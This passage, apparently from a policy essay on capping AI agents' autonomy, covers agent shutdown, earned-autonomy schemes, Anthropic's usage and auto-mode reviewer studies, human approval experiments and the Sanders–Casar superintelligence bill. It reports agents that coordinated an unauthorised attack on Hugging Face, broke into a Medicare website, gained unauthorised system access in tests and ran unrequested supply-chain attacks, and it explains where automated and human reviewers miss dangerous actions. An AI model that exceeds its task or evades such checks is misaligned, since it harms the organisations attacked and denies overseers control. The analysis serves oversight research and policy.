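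Stopping the agents only partly worked. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators of the attack, ended at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down. The remaining agents kept their access until Hugging Face locked them out the next day, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July. A command to stop a tree of agents follows the record of which agent started which, but before a group of peers can be stopped, someone has to notice that it exists and find its members.

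Isolation and monitoring therefore matter more here than any limit on spawning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors already knowing what had happened. Another limit would let agents message only others on the same task, through a channel that people can inspect. OpenAI already has such a channel for approved teamwork, and Anthropic explains that Claude Code can pass findings between one user's sessions. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If so, restricting that training might help, but the company has published no experiment that tests this explanation. The independent tests that Tsipursky proposes in Common Dreams would also check whether agents coordinate.

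### Ordinary program calls and hired agents

Any rule that counts sub-agents has to distinguish them from ordinary software. The shop's agent might send a label to a translation model, which returns one answer. It might also call a research service whose model searches 40 websites before it replies. To the calling agent, both are tools that take in text and return text. A Claude Code script is a normal JavaScript program in which a single function starts a sub-agent.

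One workable test is whether the called system chooses its own tool calls over several steps. The research service would count as an agent and the translator would not. But the shop may not be able to see how the service works, and the service's supplier could turn a simple model into an agent without telling anyone. An agent with an unrestricted terminal could also start another agent by typing a command, without using the tool that the limit covers.

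Limits on shared resources avoid much of this problem. If everything that works on the label checks shares one $100 budget and one allowance of model use, the shop does not have to decide which programs are agents. Counting agents is still useful for spotting a runaway loop, but a law that relied on the count would give developers a reason to relabel their sub-agents as tools.

Agents are harder to limit when they hire agents from other companies. Suppose each of the shop's 125 product agents hires an outside agent to test a supplier's claims, and each of those starts five more. The shop's request now occupies another 750 agents that are missing from its count. The shop cannot stop them directly or read their logs. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would show the shop how independently each hired agent operates, but not how many others that agent starts.

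A shop hires a laboratory's agent because it can book tests that the shop's own agents cannot, so the hired agent's authority can't simply be a smaller part of the shop's. The shop would have to restrict what its agents may ask for, share and pay, and the laboratory would have to restrict what its agent may do for a customer. A contract could also fix the price, forbid further hiring without consent, and require the laboratory to stop work on request. Mohanty recommends common technical standards for identifying agents and attributing their actions, with AI safety institutes taking the lead. Those standards would help the shop find out which company's agent had made a mistake, but the shop and the laboratory would still need to agree on who pays for it.

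## The view that autonomy should widen as evidence of reliability grows

Many agent developers, and many businesses that use agents, think an agent should gain autonomy by doing a kind of work reliably and lose autonomy after failures. Under a fixed cap, people would keep approving work that an agent has long done well, and would waste more time doing so as models improved.

### Why supporters object to fixed limits

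Part of the objection is about staff time. In TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, an executive at the software company Gearset imagines a team that normally reviews ten software changes but produces 40 with agents. If a person must still check each decision, the executive argues, the work waits in a longer queue. At half an hour per change, the reviews would take 20 hours instead of five.

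Supporters also argue that oversight doesn't require people to approve every action an agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against requiring approval of every action, which the company thinks would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but many workers seem to share its preference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Securing the Leap to Autonomous AI* reports that 70% of employees are comfortable with AI acting autonomously if they can step in, though their comfort doesn't show that the arrangement is safe.

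Yoon (2026) argues in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, that a better model does not by itself justify giving an agent more freedom. She would ask whether people can easily check the agent's work and undo its mistakes. An agent could work unsupervised when both are easy, but would remain an assistant when neither is. Her rule explains why programmers have gone furthest in delegating, since they can run automatic tests on new code and restore the old version.

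### Earning and losing authority

In *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, Zeltser describes how a company could do this. He sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each its own level of autonomy. An agent might read mailboxes on its own but need approval for each message it deletes. To raise a level, the company needs a documented track record, explicit limits, a business reason and the consent of a named person who is responsible for the result. A review follows a set number of failures, such as two actions in a quarter that staff have to undo.

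Each grant of autonomy also expires unless someone renews it, after which the agent again needs approval before acting. An agent whose manager forgets about it therefore loses freedom that it would keep under most permission systems.

*Soei* proposes something similar for coding agents, with five levels that run from suggesting code to releasing it unattended. An agent gains a level for one class of task at a time by passing a fixed set of tests. At the middle level, it may hand back edits without step-by-step approval only if its claims about the work are verified or flagged as unverified. To release code by itself, it must also leave a signed record of each item and a log that others can replay. An agent can also lose a level, as in Shajari's scheme for trading software.

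### What Anthropic found about agents in use

Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions is the most detailed public account of how much autonomy people give agents. Its researchers followed Claude Code sessions from start to finish. They also examined 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. They could see the immediate context of each of those calls but couldn't link the calls into sessions.

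Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent began work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of turns. It also suggests that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

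Experienced users also supervised the agent differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. They acknowledge that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the product's default settings steer beginners towards approvals. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The interruption rate doesn't measure whether users stopped the agent at the right moments.

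The agent often stopped itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

Among the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

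All of this evidence comes from one company's customers. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls and almost all of the Claude Code sessions, and trust may grow more slowly in law or medicine, where checking the work takes more effort. Claude, the model under study, also classified the data, and privacy rules kept the company's staff from inspecting most of what it classified. When they did check, they found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. They couldn't always tell real actions from tests, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Judging one tool call at a time also misses harm that builds up over several reversible steps.

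Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic's researchers conclude from the February study that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. First, the longest turns grew steadily. If skill alone set the limit, turns should have jumped in length with each new model, so the researchers infer that existing models could already have worked longer. Second, between August and December, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks inside Anthropic doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The researchers also compare their figures with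 METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. For this comparison, they put the 99.9th percentile turn at about 42 minutes.

The comparison with METR is the weakest part, and the researchers warn that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR measures how long a person would need to do a task, while Anthropic measures how long the agent runs. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers seven hours of human work, which is longer than METR's estimate.

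The other two reasons have alternative explanations. Steady growth could come from more ambitious projects or improvements to the product. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, observed that the longest turns recovered when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which would suggest that the model's skill does matter. Results could also improve with fewer interventions if the models were getting better and people were adjusting their supervision to match, with no autonomy left unused. Some of the gap may be deliberate, since some users want to decide what gets built.

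Anthropic observed only what users chose to do. To measure the overhang directly, researchers would have to give randomly chosen sessions more autonomy and compare the errors and the effort needed to repair them. The study makes some overhang in programming plausible but does not estimate its size.

### How automated review works in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a setting that gives Claude Code more autonomy without removing every check (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). When it is on, another model reviews risky actions in place of the user.

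In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because reading changes nothing and the user can reverse the edits. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to the reviewing model. It first runs a fast check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the model reasons through the case in a slower check and makes the final decision. The model is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

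Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete the copies on a shared server. The reviewer should refuse, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the software ends the session. Refusals are counted only within a single session, so the limits guard against an agent that keeps trying after refusals but don't give it a lasting record.

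In early tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, which the company treats as false alarms. It missed 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that staff examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The 17% figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic had few cases because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work and somebody has to notice and record it. The company has since strengthened the reviewer, compared it with human reviewers in an experiment and made it the default for many users. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

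### Agents that learn when to ask

An agent that knew when to consult a person would need less outside review. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study how it might learn this. At each step the agent either acts or asks, and at the same time the person either trusts it or oversees. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Both receive the same reward:

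*R* = −*λ* × (unsafe action) − *c*₁ × (agent asks) − *c*₂ × (person oversees)

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, *λ* was 50 and each of the other penalties was 0.1. Asking and overseeing together add a penalty of 0.2, so in a single step they are worthwhile if they remove a risk of more than 0.4% (0.004 × 50 = 0.2). Because both players have the same goal, the agent can't gain by acting alone in a way that makes the person worse off.

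Overman and Bayati tested this on a grid where an agent had learned an efficient route before they placed lava across it. About 15% of runs ended in a violation at first, but none did after 2,500 rounds of training. The share of steps in which the two players asked and oversaw also fell, from about half to about 28%. Overman and Bayati also trained language models on 144 office and household scenarios, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, and report fewer safety violations.

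A language model played the human in those scenarios, so nobody yet knows whether the method works with people, who get tired or misunderstand. The method also requires designers to specify beforehand which actions are unsafe. The agent learned by making unsafe moves, which were harmless on a grid but would be expensive in a payroll system. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the model to cases where the agent knows something about the quality of its proposal that the person can't see, but its exact results apply only to one-off decisions.

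Agents now on sale are not very good at judging when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were almost identical, but one contained a reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. A model passed a pair only if it held back on that task and did the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59% of those they shouldn't. They were no more cautious when the action would change something. Several cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

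The test predates GPT-6 Astra and other recent models, which may do better. In the tasks where the warning appeared partway through, the agents had seen it in 74% of the failures and carried on, so the problem isn't always a failure to notice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a similar gap in question answering. Models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but they usually answered without asking what the user meant.

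### What record would justify more authority?

A useful record has to cover the same kind of work the agent will be doing, and whole tasks rather than single steps. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right will complete 20 dependent steps without error only 36% of the time, if errors are independent. The required standard of reliability should also rise with autonomy, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends. Programmers have tolerated unreliable coding assistants because they check the output, but an agent's errors take effect directly when it works unattended.

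Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that test results and task histories often come from the session that stands to gain authority, so an agent could influence the evidence for its own promotion. They would let such evidence widen the agent's authority only up to a ceiling the user has already set. A purchasing agent with a good record might move from $100 to $1,000 per order automatically, but only a person could raise the $1,000 ceiling. For US government agencies, FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* recommends independent evaluation before an agent may run code in live systems or alter important records.

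An agent's record of reliability may no longer apply once its model is replaced. Zhang and Zhang define an agent as its model plus its memory, tools and instructions. They would measure it again after a change of model unless the original permission covered that kind of change. Results from Liu and colleagues support this caution. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, but in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models were better at completing tasks and worse at holding back. A company that upgraded because of higher task scores could have ended up with an agent that needed more supervision.

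Rare failures are the hardest to rule out. Suppose an agent completes 300 tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

A record of about 300 tasks without a failure is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 1%. An agent with that rate would fail three times, on average, in its next 300 tasks. For any clean record of *n* tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure raises the number of tasks needed to show a rate below 1% from about 300 to 473.

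These figures assume that future work resembles past work and that people notice every failure. They also apply only to the kind of action in the record. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a run of 300 actions would include only two or three of them, so a clean result would provide very little evidence about how the agent handles irreversible actions. Model changes also limit how much evidence can accumulate. An agent that does ten tasks a day and gets a new model every three months completes at most about 900 tasks on each model. Even without a failure, that is only enough to support an upper limit of about 0.33% on its failure rate.

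Companies can assess an agent's reliability faster by staging dangerous situations in tests. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is forged, and a company slips 300 forgeries into a test queue. If the agent catches them all, it probably misses no more than 1% of similar forgeries, so it would pay a forged invoice at most about once in every 100,000 invoices. Ordinary work would provide the same evidence only after about 300,000 invoices without a mistake. But the test covers only the tricks testers thought of, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

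Earned autonomy works best for frequent tasks whose mistakes people can see and undo. A shop whose agent makes 20 payments of $80,000 a month would need 125 years of error-free payments to show that the agent's failure rate is below one in 10,000. Payments like these would still need a fixed ceiling or a person's approval, however good the agent's record looked.

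## The view that autonomy is the wrong thing to limit

People who would widen an agent's autonomy as its record improves still assume that autonomy is the right thing to control. Two groups that agree on little else reject that assumption. The first would limit the capability of the models themselves, usually by restricting training, because it expects caps on agents to fail. The second, which includes the US administration, expects binding limits to do more harm than good.

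### How little it takes to make an agent

Suppose a developer decides that a new model is too dangerous to act alone and sells it only as a chatbot, without tools. A customer can get round this by writing a scaffold, a program that gives the model a terminal as its only tool. A basic scaffold takes a few dozen lines of code, and customers can use open-source software such as OpenClaw instead of writing their own.

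A developer may spend months and a great deal of money training a model that a customer then makes autonomous in an afternoon. People who would limit capability therefore want the law to regulate training, which few companies can afford and which outsiders can detect from the chips it needs.

Developers train models to use tools and stay on course through long tasks, and an improvised agent whose model lacks that training may go off course after a few steps. The short program also doesn't give the agent any authority. A bank that wants a second person to approve large transfers will want that whatever software sends the request. The ease of making agents is therefore a strong argument against caps that exist only in the developer's own product, but a much weaker one against limits that the bank enforces.

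Copied models raise a similar problem. A model's skill is in its weights, a large file of numbers, while a cap on its autonomy is usually in the scaffold or on the developer's servers. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer releases them openly, gets the skill without the cap, and the developer can't count the copy's actions or switch it off. Training the model to ask before it acts helps only a little, because whoever holds the weights can train that habit out.

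Here a limit on training can prevent theft in a way no cap on autonomy can, because a model that was never trained can't be stolen. It comes too late for models whose weights are already in circulation. Organisations can still defend against those models by restricting what each of their own passwords gives access to, but every potential victim has to do this.

### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

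A cap also has to hold against an agent skilled enough to get past it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during testing, and that one of Meta's models hacked another company. OpenAI has acknowledged that the models behind the Hugging Face attack accessed four other publicly available services.

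The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of how often agents do this in simulation. A pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra may be more willing than Sol to leave its task, or it may just succeed more often when it does. If both models attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, Sol would complete attacks in 6.3% of runs and Astra in about 29%, very close to what the institute found. Either explanation supports limiting capability, because a more skilled model does more harm even if it leaves its task no more often than its predecessor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic shortly before the bill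 appeared, expects systems that can "hack anything", according to Global News, and withholding a password would do little to stop such a system.

Supporters of caps can reply that in several of these cases people had not put the limits fully in place. Meta's model had internet access because of a misconfigured test. Anthropic's models reached the internet from other companies' test environments, and Anadolu Agency reports that those tests were misconfigured too. In the British simulation, the software that normally blocks dangerous cyber activity by Astra was switched off, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from the product customers use. On this reading, the incidents are a reason to build technical limits that don't depend on the agent's cooperation, rather than to give up on limits.

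That is true, but the mistakes occurred in tests of models from some of the richest AI companies in the world. If each of 10,000 ordinary businesses has a 1% chance per year of leaving a similar gap, about 100 will do so every year. Technical limits have to work despite that rate of human error, and a less capable model would do less damage when they failed.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would ban and pause

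The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill Tsipursky was answering, would limit AI capability under US law. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

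*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the ban extends to acquiring and distributing such systems, so it would apply to someone who passed on a stolen copy.

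Sanders and Casar had earlier set a lower bar in their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Including modifiable systems addresses the problem of the chatbot and the short program, since a developer could not escape the ban by selling a model without tools. The early wording would also cover a system that only equals people, which might escape a definition that requires it to beat them. That difference could matter for Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement and which its president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

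The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take over 300 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take less than 12 days. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Congress could therefore prolong the pause for years, without voting to do so, by leaving the department short of staff.

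After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A further ban covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. The bill would also halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, according to the sponsors' announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

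Much would depend on how the department interpreted those phrases. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models already in use showed deceptive behaviour, so a literal reading of "deceive humans" could cover products now on sale. AI companies also use their agents for some of their own research, and the department would have to decide when that counts as developing new AI "instead of humans".

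Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department could also order the owner of a dangerous system to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide. Disconnecting a system reduces its authority but not its capability, so even this bill doesn't rely on capability limits alone.

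The bill remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who don't speak for their companies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the risk seriously but wants "a more measured approach". In March, Sanders introduced a separate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would restrict AI capability by halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI is seeking a similar ban on superintelligence. One supporter there, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, compared such a system to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

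If the pause had begun on the day it was announced, the models behind the summer's incidents would still have existed, and only the department's other powers could have restrained them. The pause would also do nothing about harm that takes little skill, such as a modest model with a payment credential sending $80,000 to the wrong supplier. Limits on capability suit the catastrophes that Sanders and Casar describe, but a shop or a hospital would still have to decide what its agents may do.

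### Slowing the frontier without a ban

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities, but more gradually. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest. He wrote that within four years, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

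Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps, according to the news agency ANI. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Amodei wants to slow progress in the strongest models, and none of the three steps limits what a customer's agent may do. Evaluators can find out how fast capability is rising, but slowing it depends on the other two steps, which need rivals to agree.

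Sanders rejects this gradual approach. When he introduced the bill, he argued that a driver racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" instead of slowing down, according to Stan. His office complained that AI companies had promised to halt if their technology became hard to operate safely, but none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so, MeriTalk reports. That was too sweeping, since OpenAI had delayed large training runs after the July attack. Casar made a better argument against relying on promises when he told reporters that companies in no other industry make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk.

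### The benefits that limits would forgo

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* also quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." In the same speech he ordered the government to write "super intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence", so he may have meant AI in general rather than the systems the bill would ban.

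His administration does accept some oversight if companies can decline it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that in June he signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. He has also announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar to lead federal policy.

The economic case against limits can be put as a comparison. Let *b* be the yearly benefit that a limit holds back and *t* the number of years it lasts. Let *H* be the cost of the harm it guards against and Δ*p* the amount by which it lowers the probability of that harm. The limit is worth having only if

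Δ*p* × *H* > *b* × *t*

If a two-year limit prevents $10 million a year in benefits, and the harm would cost $2 billion, the limit has to lower the probability of harm by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. Opponents can fairly say that nobody has measured Δ*p* for any cap on agents, and that if *H* is the end of humanity, the expected harm avoided becomes so large that it would justify almost any restriction, however weak the evidence. People who fear catastrophe accept that Δ*p* has not been measured, but reply that a measurement would come only after the disaster.

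The size of *b* also depends heavily on the kind of limit. A pause on training withholds everything the next model could have done, while a cap on autonomy delays work only by the time people spend approving things. Suppose an agent suggests compounds for a drug company to test, and a chemist approves each day's list. This adds perhaps a day to a project whose clinical trials will take years. But for an agent that answers customers within seconds, waiting for approval would remove most of the benefit. Lost benefits are therefore a good argument against a uniform cap, but a poor one against requiring approval for a few slow, high-stakes decisions. The argument is also weaker against the Sanders–Casar bill than the bill's critics suggest, because the bill would leave many existing systems in use. Casar said he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs".

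### Losing ground to rivals abroad

A law binds only the companies within its jurisdiction. If American businesses must check their agents' work and Chinese businesses need not, the Chinese ones may work faster and win customers. The next generation of AI might then come from developers who take fewer precautions, and American businesses would have lost customers because of a limit that made nobody safer. Trump described higher stakes in September, when he said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Some people in the technology industry object more narrowly that the United States shouldn't impose a mandatory domestic pause before it has an international agreement.

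Trump weakened his own argument by adding that the United States leads China "by a lot", since a country with a large lead can accept some delay without losing it. The argument is also weaker against a cap on agents than against a pause in training, because a country could lift the cap within days if a rival pulled ahead. That difference is smaller for agents that do AI research, because capping them might also slow model development.

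Others see the rivalry as a reason for the two countries to negotiate. Sanders urged Trump to work with Chinese President Xi Jinping on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and Steinhauser wants a deal that is "enforceable" and "verifiable". The bill would make such agreements US policy and use export controls to hinder development elsewhere. Trump told the UN that the US rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI".

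Limits on training are easier to verify than limits on autonomy. Inspectors can look for the large data centres that a training run needs, and chips could report their activity, as Aguirre proposes. A cap on autonomy is a setting in ordinary software that a company could change soon after inspectors left. If the United States will accept only limits that it can verify in China, it will be less likely to accept limits on agents than limits on chips.

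### Rules that go out of date

A law limiting autonomy may be out of date by the time it takes effect, because legislators write rules for the systems they know. METR's latest estimate is that the length of the tasks agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that continued for the two years it might take to pass a law and bring it into force, the length would grow about a hundredfold (24 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings). A law drafted for agents that can do a week's work would then apply to agents that can do about two years' work. By then, a limit of 50 actions between approvals might be needlessly strict for routine jobs, or useless because each action did much more.

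Training thresholds have the same defect. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of skill every year, then after five years developers could match a model at the 10^25 threshold with about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the pause would no longer cover the new model. Amodei's comparison with Treebeard illustrates the opposite danger, that institutions may act too late if they wait for the technology to settle before making rules.

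The sponsors respond that the new department would write the detailed rules, since an agency can revise a number faster than Congress can amend a statute. Some people outside the progressive wing also want Congress to move faster. ExecutiveGov reports that in September a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments.

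Limits on authority should go out of date more slowly than limits on capability or on the number of actions. A rule that a person must approve any payment above $20,000 doesn't refer to a particular model, so it would mean the same thing after ten upgrades. But each upgrade may make the agent better at finding ways to move the money without triggering the rule.

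## Whether human approval restrains agents in practice

Most caps on agents rely on a person to read requests and approve or refuse them. For example, a rule that a person must approve every payment above $20,000 protects a company only if that person refuses the bad ones. Researchers have begun to measure how well people review such requests, and have found that they mostly do it poorly.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

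Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default for many Claude Code users. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

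They caught the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The model behind Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the other cases:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

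Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% (937) to 89.6% (943). The gain was small because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the model allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

Detection was worse in long sessions. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's detection rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even testers who saw the command early approved it about 83% of the time.

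The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer whose own customer database could be deleted might read more carefully than someone paid to finish a session in a borrowed environment. Each tester also got only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people become more careful after a mistake. And it measured only how many dangerous commands each reviewer caught, so a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score. The model probably wasn't refusing everything, since it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier tests, but those were different actions.

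Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent and wants customers to let it run for longer. These weaknesses cannot easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the 13.6% could be far too low for people protecting their own work. When Anthropic introduced automated review, it wrote that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The experiment measured typical reviewers, and a company could choose and train better ones.

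### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level the company tested.

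This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but the users chose their own modes. People who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was dangerous, in which case they would have had more serious accidents under either mode. Many users of manual approval had also turned off prompts for whole classes of commands, so some of the harmful actions may never have triggered a prompt.

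The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had the same total number of sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions and 2,625 of the automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. The figures are therefore consistent with the experiment but support it only modestly.

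### What older research would predict

People who study automation in factories and cockpits would have expected these findings. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) links the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the experience they need to step in when the machine fails. One person interviewed for the 2026 paper said her coding skills were "getting rusty" because she generated everything with AI.

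Later researchers described automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated recommendation instead of looking for other information. An agent's request to run a command is much like a recommendation, since the agent has already judged that the command would help. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) notes that people's attention declines when they monitor something for a long time, as Mackworth demonstrated, and that they respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user may approve hundreds of harmless ones before it appears.

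Ben Green applied this kind of evidence to law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make a faulty system seem acceptable. He proposed that agencies show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. By that standard, a law requiring human approval for agents' actions should also require tests of the approvers.

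### Newer studies of people supervising agents

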